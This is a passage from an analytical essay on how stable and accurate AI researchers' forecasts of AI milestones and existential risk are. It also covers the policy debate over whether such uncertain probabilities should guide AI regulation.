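Even a small chance that the researchers misunderstood the questions greatly weakens the finding, because a misunderstanding would produce the gap whether or not they had good evidence. The 17-year gap between the two question formats is therefore more useful than its size suggests, since both formats plainly ask about the same event. If a gap of 17 years would appear half the time when forecasts have a weak evidential basis and a fifth of the time when they have a strong one, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5 in favor of a weak basis.

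| Finding (all probabilities invented) | If the basis is weak | If the basis is strong | Ratio | Confidence in a weak basis, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some framing effect | 98% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 17-year gap, same event | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 70-year gap, same event | 15% | 1% | 15 | 94% |
| 70-year gap, 10% chance of different events | 23.5% | 10.9% | 2.2 | 68% |

Multiplying these ratios together would be a mistake. Anyone who knows about the 17-year gap already knows there is a framing effect. The two gaps also come from the same survey, so one habit, such as giving little thought to distant dates, could have produced both.

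### Whether seventy years is a large effect

The result depends heavily on the 1% in the third row, and the studies of other experts give some reason to think that figure is too low. To compare effects measured in different units, researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of answers within a group. By a standard conversion, the philosophers' swing from 32% to 79% is about 1.1 standard deviations. The anchoring effect in legal decisions was between 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations.

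A rough calculation for AI researchers gives a similar number. Among the 2023 respondents who named years, the median 50% point was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The middle 70% of answers about FAOL ran from 20 to 200 years. If the answers follow a bell curve on a scale where each doubling is an equal step, the gap between the two medians is about 1.1 standard deviations. Relative to how much respondents disagree, then, the gap is no larger than the effect of a few words on philosophers. Raising the 1% to 5% would cut the ratio from 15 to 3.

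However, this measure understates how unstable the AI researchers' answers are. It makes an effect look small when people disagree a lot, and they may disagree because they have little evidence. Measured as a proportion, the wait for FAOL is 3.5 times the wait for HLMI. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, random numbers changed the prices students would pay for a keyboard by the same factor. Proportion is the better measure for judging evidence about a date, because someone who knows roughly when something will happen won't change their answer from 20 years to 70 when the wording changes, however much other people disagree.

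Researchers could replace some of the invented numbers by putting ESPAI's two question formats to demographers. They could ask half of them by which years the world's population will have peaked with 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and the other half how likely it is to have peaked within 10, 20 and 40 years. Demographers have long records of births and deaths to work from, and most of the people who will be adults in 20 years are already alive. If the change of format also doubled the time until their 50% date, the same doubling among AI researchers would be poor evidence that their forecasts have a weak basis. If it moved the demographers' date by only a year or two, the case against the AI researchers would be much stronger.

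## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Accuracy is a separate test from stability. People who ignore the evidence can make stable forecasts, and someone who keeps changing their predicted dates may still be right more often than chance. If researchers' opinions have no evidential basis, their forecasts should on average be no more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change or that recent trends will continue.

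Failing to beat a rule is less telling, because the rule may use good evidence. An expert who studies a trend carefully and decides to extend it will do exactly as well as a rule that extends the trend. That result would show only that the expert's other knowledge added little.

### Calibration and the direction of errors

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Some milestones should therefore arrive early even when the forecasts are well calibrated. Out of 32 milestones, about 16 should arrive before the date by which the forecaster gave them a 50% chance, and about three before the date for a 10% chance.

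Calibration alone doesn't show much knowledge. Suppose that 11 of the 32 milestones happen by some year. A forecaster who gave every one of them a 34% chance would be perfectly calibrated without having any idea which would happen. The Brier score detects this. For each event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Giving everything 34% scores 0.23 on average, while giving 80% to the 11 that happened and 10% to the rest scores 0.02.

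It also matters whether errors are random or mostly in one direction. The forecasts are still a fair guide to the overall pace of progress if half of the milestones come five years early and half come five years late, but not if all of them come five years early. Errors in the same direction can share a cause, since one invention may achieve many milestones at once. A list of 32 milestones can therefore contain far fewer than 32 independent tests of the forecasts.

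### From poker to the Riemann hypothesis

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI forecasts for 32 tasks with what AI had achieved by 2023. This table combines some of Alexander's dates and grades with 2023 forecasts from Grace and colleagues and with later events:

| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | Given in 2022 | Given in 2023 | What happened |
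|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | Reached in 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | Reached in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | By 2033 | Reached in 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 | Not reached by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not reached by 2023 |
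| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 | Reached by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Reached in 2026, at least for the proofs |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | Reached in 2026 |

(The 2016 and 2022 dates are median answers and the 2023 dates come from average curves, so small differences between the columns mean little. "By 2033" means that the task was one of the 33, out of 39, that respondents put within ten years.)

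The 2016 respondents did well on the tasks they expected soonest. Eleven tasks had a median date of 2023 or earlier, and by Alexander's grades five of them had happened by 2023, which is close to what good calibration would produce. Six of the 21 tasks with later median dates had also happened by then, which is unsurprising too.

Alexander concludes that respondents weren't biased in either direction, because six milestones came early and six came late. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the early and late groups came from different sets of tasks. In 2023, a task forecast for 2026 could be counted only if it had already been achieved, while a task could be counted as late only if its forecast date had passed.

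The 2016 forecasts also look more or less accurate depending on how the analyst summarises them. Alexander calls the forecast for history essays exactly right, because the median answer for a 50% chance was 2023. In 2017, Grace and colleagues published a date of 2026, which they got by pooling the two question formats.

Grading the forecasts also requires judgement. Alexander counts two tasks, transcribing speech and making a video of a scene from a new angle, as achieved in his scoring of the 2016 survey but not of the 2022 survey. The questions also asked when a task would be "feasible", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Perhaps a leading laboratory could have built a system that beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020, and none thought it worth the effort. If so, a forecast that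 seems too early may have been right.

### Forecasting things that had already happened

The 2022 respondents did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had arrived by 2023, all earlier than the median respondent expected. None could have come late by then, because all the median dates in the 2022 survey were 2024 or later. But respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 milestones would be expected to arrive that early.

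Some of these milestones had already been reached when respondents forecast them. A program called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, and three judges agreed that this satisfied the poker milestone, but in 2022 the median respondent expected the milestone to be reached in 2027. The evidence was public, but most respondents presumably either hadn't heard of it or didn't think of it. In either case they failed to use available evidence, which doesn't suggest that there was none.

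Respondents might also have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done, and so read the question as asking for more. Alexander checks this with five milestones that the judges thought ChatGPT met. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, so these questions weren't about something already done. The median forecasts for the five milestones were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

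The same product caused all five errors, so they are closer to one error than to five. They are still serious, because the correct answer for each milestone was probably zero years, given the definition of "feasible". OpenAI was only months from reaching each one.

Alexander suggests that respondents may choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever year they are asked. They would give easy tasks about three years, moderately hard ones five to ten, and very hard ones about 50. In 2016 the moderately hard tasks were five to ten years away, so this habit would have produced accurate forecasts by luck. By 2022 AI could already do some of them, so the same numbers were badly wrong.

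The dates partly support this idea. Between the surveys, the median date shifted three years further into the future. It would not have shifted if respondents had kept to the same calendar years, and it would have shifted six years if they had kept to the same number of years ahead. The passage of time justifies some of the shift, but not for the tasks that AI had achieved in the meantime.

The mathematics forecasts don't fit this pattern. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for AI matching the best Putnam entrants moved 24 years earlier, and the date for it proving publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier. These revisions were among the largest in the series, and both brought the forecasts closer to what happened. Only 45 people gave a date for the Putnam milestone in 2016, and only 31 gave one for the theorem milestone, so chance may explain part of the movement.

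### The mathematics milestones

The Putnam is an annual undergraduate contest with very hard problems whose answers the organisers know. The next harder milestone requires AI to prove new theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to choose which theorems to prove. The hardest requires it to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about how prime numbers are distributed. Respondents to the 2023 survey had given AI a 50% chance of solving such a problem by 2050. The question specified a solution "without more input from humans", so a joint effort might not strictly qualify. But by then AI had solved several other famous open problems, and it is hard to read the question in a way that puts the milestone far from 2026.

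A proof after three years doesn't by itself contradict a forecast of a 50% chance within 27 years. On the simplest kind of curve, the one that described Ana's and Ben's answers, that forecast implies about a 7% chance within three years. However, publishable theorems also came long before their forecast date of 2045. The two early results probably share a cause, so together they are stronger evidence that the forecasts were too late than one alone, but weaker than two independent results would be.

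A year before the proof, experts still expected a fairly long wait. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions between 18 August and 15 September 2025, including one on whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. The top quarter gave it at least 81%, and the bottom quarter 30% or less.

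The median expert correctly put the probability above 50%, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles the question 14 years before its deadline. The Brier score is 0.16 for someone who said 60%, about 0.04 for someone who said 81% and 0.49 for someone who said 30%. One question isn't enough to tell whether the forecasters who gave high probabilities understood mathematical AI better or gave high numbers for everything.

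The forecast looks less impressive over a shorter period. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would imply about 7% in the 14 months before the proof. Most experts probably expected AI to improve over time, which would make the implied chance in those first months even lower. LEAP's experts seem to have been right that AI would do important mathematics but wrong about how soon.

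### Right order, wrong dates?

Like the students' prices in the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, researchers' dates may be individually arbitrary but sensible relative to one another. If so, the milestones should arrive roughly in the order the researchers gave. The forecasts would then have a partial evidential basis, because researchers would know which problems are harder but not how fast the field will solve them.

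For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did. A perfect ordering would give 1 and a random one about 0. Respondents expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players before it achieved any other task, but it had still not done so in 2023.

The 2016 order was only a little better. AI had achieved 45% of the tasks with dates up to 2023 and 29% of the tasks with later dates. With so few tasks, this difference could easily be due to chance.

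These are harsh tests, because many tasks had nearly the same date. Eighteen of the 32 dates from 2022 were within a year of 2027, and nobody could reliably order tasks with dates that close. Also, Alexander could grade only the first few years of results. Tasks far apart in the forecasts provide a better test, but some of those came in the wrong order too. The 2023 respondents expected AI to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 2040 and to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis ten years later. The wiring milestone requires a robot to work from a one-sentence instruction, and none appears to have done so.

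Respondents did get the order right within mathematics. In 2016 and 2022 they put the Putnam competition well before publishable theorems, and in 2023 they put publishable theorems before famous open problems. But this isn't strong evidence of expertise, because most people could work out from the descriptions that problems with known answers are easier than problems without them.

The forecasters' mistakes were mainly about which fields would advance faster. In Alexander's grades of the 2016 forecasts, the tasks that AI achieved earlier than forecast mostly involved language and code, such as answering open-ended questions and writing Python. The overdue tasks included three games, laundry and telephone banking. The 2016 survey began in May, two months after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, so games may have seemed the most promising area.

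A similar mistake seems to have affected forecasts about mathematics after ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that, among people who named years, the expected wait for publishable theorems stayed almost the same between 2022 and 2023, while the wait for a bestselling novel or story fell by about six years. The confidence interval for theorems is wide, about seven years either way. Still, respondents seem to have treated better language models as evidence of progress in writing but not in mathematics, and the systems that now prove theorems were developed from those models.

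This suggests that researchers had some basis for ranking problems within a field they understood, but little basis for predicting which methods would spread to other fields. HLMI and FAOL depend on every field, so knowing which methods will spread matters more for predicting their dates.

### Forecasters against simple rules

None of the ESPAI comparisons tests the forecasts against a simple rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* makes this comparison, using the 38 of 172 XPT questions whose answers are now known. The questions cover AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

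Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. These combined forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they were not better than the trend rule.

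Participants did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is about the gap between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%. Participants therefore had some relevant knowledge or skill that most people lack, even if a trend line captured most of its value.

On AI, both groups erred in the same direction. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

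| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results a higher probability than the other group did, averaging 24.6% compared with 9.7%. This is some of the best evidence that subject knowledge helps with AI forecasts, although four related results are a small sample. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

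Participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Adjusting every technology forecast to assume faster progress would have made these forecasts less accurate.

### One year ahead

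AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and the research organisation Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they differ a lot from the typical ESPAI respondent.

| Quantity | Starting value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
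| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

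The median forecast was more accurate than predicting no change on all five benchmarks. Its advantage was smaller than it appears on two of them, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath while people could still submit forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, predicting no change from 71.7% would have been only slightly worse than the median forecast of 88%. For public concern, predicting no change was clearly more accurate than the respondents' forecasts.

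The revenue forecasts had the largest error in dollars, partly because they started from an outdated figure. The three companies' combined rate was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Epoch AI notes that many respondents assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, but even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew faster than most respondents expected, although they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else.

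People seem to forecast best when they have a recent series of numbers to extend, as they had for benchmarks. ESPAI respondents have no such series for HLMI, because nobody measures how close AI is to doing every task.

### Why short-range results say little about the long range

Forecasters who were accurate over a year or two still disagree about the distant future, so their accuracy doesn't help to settle the larger disputes. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still put HLMI decades away, if they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult.

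The long-range forecasts have hardly been tested. In 2016, researchers gave a 10% chance that HLMI would exist by 2025, and it didn't. They had therefore given the actual outcome a 90% chance, while someone who gave HLMI only a 1% chance would have given it 99%. The outcome favours the lower forecast by a ratio of only 1.1, which is very weak evidence. FAOL is further away still, and most respondents will not live to see their forecasts scored.

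In 2023 researchers expected HLMI to arrive three years before AI solved a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. AI has since solved such a problem, but machines still can't do every task. The early solution is a good reason to doubt the 2023 dates, but it isn't enough to work out how much earlier the HLMI date should be. It is even weaker evidence about FAOL, which depends on the last job to be automated.

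Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to check. Years without an extinction are likely under both a 5% estimate and a 0.01% estimate, so they do little to show which is more accurate, and nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction. The next useful results will come from the XPT questions that close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

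## What unstable expert opinion can still support

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can check forecasts of HLMI or extinction. If those forecasts have a weak evidential basis, that might seem a reason for policymakers to ignore them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should ignore estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or something comparably permanent, on these grounds.

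### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models because it puts the risk of extinction at 10% must therefore explain that figure to the public. They think a forecaster can try to justify the figure with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but that none of these works for AI.

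An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called the reference class. Choosing a class always takes judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

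A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't show whether people could control such an AI.

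The remaining basis for these forecasts is judgement, and experts' judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, even after months of debate. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, without quantitative models. Averaging such guesses doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers do share one, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to enter the field. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' aggregate numbers.

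### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

People sometimes trust a forecaster who can't explain a number but has often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't justify such trust for rare risks. Two forecasters, F and G, forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and so does G, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. G therefore gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance, which is 10,000 times too high.

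F is the better forecaster, but the scores hardly show it. Only 1% of events have a true probability p below 1%, and on those G's Brier score is worse by an average of (0.01 − p)², or about 0.00003. Over all events, the difference shrinks to about 0.0000003. Luck matters far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores typically varies by

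√(0.1/N)

N must be about a trillion for this to fall to 0.0000003. They calculate that the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would require about 100 million forecasts.

These huge numbers depend partly on the set-up. If F and G forecast the same events, luck would affect both equally on 99% of them, and roughly 100,000 events would be enough under either scoring rule. A test using only rare events would need even fewer. Suppose G gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance was one in a million. If G were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening, so if none did, that would be good evidence that G's numbers were too high.

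But such a test would have to use events like lottery wins and equipment failures, and someone who forecasts those well may have no insight into AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an excellent election forecaster who predicts that aliens will land within a year. The lack of a reference class is therefore a bigger problem than the arithmetic of scoring, because without one nobody can tell whose forecasting skill carries over to AI.

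They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% will get the best expected score by reporting the mean, 3.4%, although two of the three possibilities are far lower. This objection is weaker, because 3.4% is also the correct figure for comparing expected costs and benefits.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy, and that better evidence could in theory make estimates of existential risk usable too.

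### Why people go on using them

Katja Grace gives two reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for publishing researchers' guesses even if they are unreliable. One is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That could reassure the public if it were true, but the survey shows that it isn't. This use doesn't require any of the answers to be accurate.

Grace's other reason is that policy rests on guesses anyway. A government that lets companies develop AI freely is guessing about the harms just as much as one that regulates them. Where no trustworthy model exists, Grace prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whichever official has to decide. Her argument shows that ignoring the survey wouldn't free policy from guesswork, but not that the researchers' guesses about extinction are better than the officials'. Grace also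 doesn't want governments to act on the exact figures, which she thinks usually warrant urgent and more careful analysis.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends stating probabilities even for events without a clear reference class. People make claims about the future in any case, and words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. (So do numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.)

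Hickman imagines one person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. A cyberattack using AI then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The sizes of these changes show how much the two people's expectations differed before the attack.

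The example also shows that numbers can expose an inconsistency that the words "very unlikely" would have hidden, an advantage Hickman doesn't mention. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the first person's starting figure. That person was therefore inconsistent by the rule that Carlsmith applies to predictable changes of mind.

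Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the XPT might produce different numbers if someone repeated it or framed the questions differently. Hickman welcomes changes over time because they can be informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where Hickman works, the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. This is a good answer to the complaint about repetition, since a forecast can change in response to new evidence, such as troops gathering. But it doesn't answer the complaint about framing, because a change caused by asking for odds instead of percentages provides no information about the risk.

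### If high estimates are unreliable, so are low ones

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay to ask how they can be confident about what would increase this risk if nobody can forecast it. Scott Alexander makes a more general version of the objection in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine.

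Narayanan and Kapoor defend their position by arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it concerns what governments may do, not what anyone should believe. It could justify leaving AI companies alone, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe or that restrictions would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give separate reasons for thinking restrictions would increase the risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), such as that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would create single points of failure. These reasons deserve consideration, but they are no better supported by a reference class than the arguments for extinction are.

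The objection therefore succeeds as a point about belief. It is harder to say what someone with weak evidence should believe instead.

One suggestion is a probability in the middle. Alexander says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. But nobody is that ignorant about extinction, and the rule breaks down if people apply it widely. Giving a 50% chance each to AI, disease and nuclear war as the cause of humanity's extinction this century would add up to 150%. (Alexander's own estimate for AI was 33%, and he presents it as the result of long thought.)

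A more modest number can also be badly wrong. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Some ESPAI respondents may have arrived at 5% in the same way. But we can measure Ed's error only because geologists have studied past eruptions, and nobody has a similar record for AI.

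Another suggestion is to fall back on a prior, the probability someone would give before considering the particular arguments. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* proposes starting from zero, because humanity has never gone extinct. Taken literally, this would mean that no evidence could raise the probability above zero.

Alexander shows how much the prior depends on which past cases one counts. Of about 100 major inventions since agriculture, none has wiped out humanity. But on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent species in the human lineage succeeded an earlier one, and by Alexander's account the earlier species died out every time. The formula for the untested coin, (h + 1)/(n + 2), gives 1% for the first count and 93% for the second. Both counts are debatable, and if an invention had wiped out humanity, no one would be left to count it. Giving the inventions 95% of the weight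 and the species 5% produces a prior of 5.6%, while equal weights produce 47%. The prior therefore depends largely on the weights, which no evidence fixes.

Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, thinks the dispute is about which outcome to expect by default. Modern aviation goes well unless several things fail at once, whereas a new computer program usually fails the first time someone runs it. If advanced AI is like the new program, not understanding it is a reason for pessimism.

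titotal objected in the comments that catastrophe requires a series of steps: people build the AI, it rebels, it wins, and it then kills or enslaves everyone. An overall chance of 90% requires about 97% at each step, given the ones before. Someone who gave each step 50% would end up at 6%. But one could just as easily list four things that must all go right, such as researchers learning to control AI and governments enforcing safety rules. Giving each of those 50% makes the chance of disaster 94%. As with the stranger's bag, the way of dividing up the possibilities decides the result.

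titotal also gives a warning about multiplying such guesses. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each remaining stage of the contest. Trump won it.

### A range in place of a number

If the evidence doesn't single out one probability, a person can use a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such imprecise probabilities to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion compatible with the evidence. The person's belief is the opinion of the whole committee, including its disagreements.

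A common rule for making decisions with a set of probabilities is maximality. As *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains it, one prefers option A to option B only if A has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. If A has the higher expected value under some probabilities and B under others, either choice is permissible.

Suppose a government thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0.1% and 10%, and counts the catastrophe as a loss of 10,000 points. It counts inspecting AI companies as a loss of 0.5 points and pausing development as a loss of 50. Inspections would remove a tenth of the risk, and a pause would remove half. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the net gain is 1,000p − 0.5 points from inspections and 5,000p − 50 points from a pause.

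| Option | Gain if the risk is 0.1% | Gain if it is 1% | Gain if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspections | 0.5 | 9.5 | 99.5 |
| Pause | −45 | 0 | 450 |

Inspections are better than doing nothing at any risk from 0.1% to 10%, so the government can choose them without settling on a more precise estimate. The choice between inspections and a pause remains open because it depends on whether the risk is above or below about 1.2%.

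Other rules also reject doing nothing, but they can differ on whether to choose inspections or a pause. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares three rules, all of which reject an option if another is better under every probability. That excludes doing nothing. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares a longer list, including a cautious rule that ranks options by their worst expected result and an optimistic one that ranks them by their best. The worst results all come at 10%, where the expected losses, costs included, are 900.5 points with inspections and 550 with a pause, so the cautious rule favours the pause. The best come at 0.1%, where the losses are 9.5 and 55, so the optimistic rule favours inspections.

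Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle the choice between the pause and inspections either. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, which favours the pause, but the geometric mean is 1%, which favours inspections.

The result also depends on value judgments. If the government counted extinction as a loss of 10 million points, because of all the people who would never be born, the pause would be the better choice even at 0.1%, and it would hardly matter whether experts could tell 0.1% from 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God rational.

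Someone still has to choose the ends of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", which in effect extends the range down to zero. The inspections would fail that test by half a point unless they had other benefits, such as catching ordinary security flaws. In their contribution for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list "no regret" policies that they think would pass, including research on AI risks, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. They also point out that nobody knows for certain whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk. The choice in the example would no longer be easy if inspections might give companies false confidence.

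Widening the range to avoid all arbitrary choices would make it useless. A range from 0% to 100% would settle hardly any decision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia explains that evidence could never narrow it. New evidence moves the individual opinions within the range, but those at 0% and 100% stay where they are and the rest still fill the space between them. A useful range has to exclude some opinions from the start, and choosing which ones takes judgement too.

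### How much stability each use needs

A forecast can support a decision if it stays on the same side of the decision's threshold however the question is worded. Some decisions therefore need much more stable forecasts than others.

Plans that depend on a single date need the most stable survey answers. A government planning for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence would get 2040 from one question format in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2057 from the other, and 2116 from the question about full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, rates the robustness of specific dates as low and that of the shift towards earlier dates as high.

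The direction in which forecasts move should be more reliable than the dates they give. If a question's wording shifts answers by the same amount in every round, comparing rounds cancels out the effect. But the review's rating also relies on surveys, prediction markets and computational models all having moved the same way, and the review treats these as independent. It acknowledges elsewhere that forecasters share social networks and incentives, so they could all be making the same mistake.

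The RAND review recommends treating forecasts as defence planners treat scenarios, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely each one is. Some policies are worthwhile on any timeline. A government that can evaluate AI systems competently will benefit whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Waiting for job losses before preparing to help workers makes sense only if the change is slow. For decisions like these, governments need only know that researchers find both early and late dates plausible.

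Rankings need less stability than dates or probabilities, because an influence that shifts every answer equally leaves their order unchanged. In figures from Karger and colleagues that titotal quotes, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 38% of their median for extinction from any cause. The share was 50% for experts and similar for the public, whether people answered in percentages or in odds. This agreement may not be well founded, though, because people who have no idea how to divide up a risk might also say "about half".

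Even unstable answers can refute the claim that no expert is worried. About 1,000 of ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even if nine out of ten of them would have given a tiny number in another question format, about 100 worried researchers would remain. The same survey refutes the claim that AI researchers agree catastrophe is likely, since 42% put the chance below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone needs probabilities for this purpose. They praise the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk, though they disagree with it. But a statement attracts people who already agree with it, so it can't show how common their view is, as a survey can.

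A forecast can also be a reason to look for better evidence, and disagreement among experts strengthens that reason. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent investigation if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that people can't be confident humanity would survive. In both question formats of the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Whether HLMI would be that dangerous is a separate question, which the investigation could address.

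Economists have also found a use for estimates they consider unreliable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) bases no predictions on estimates of existential risk because they are so uncertain, but it still examines how much a social planner would pay to remove the risk.

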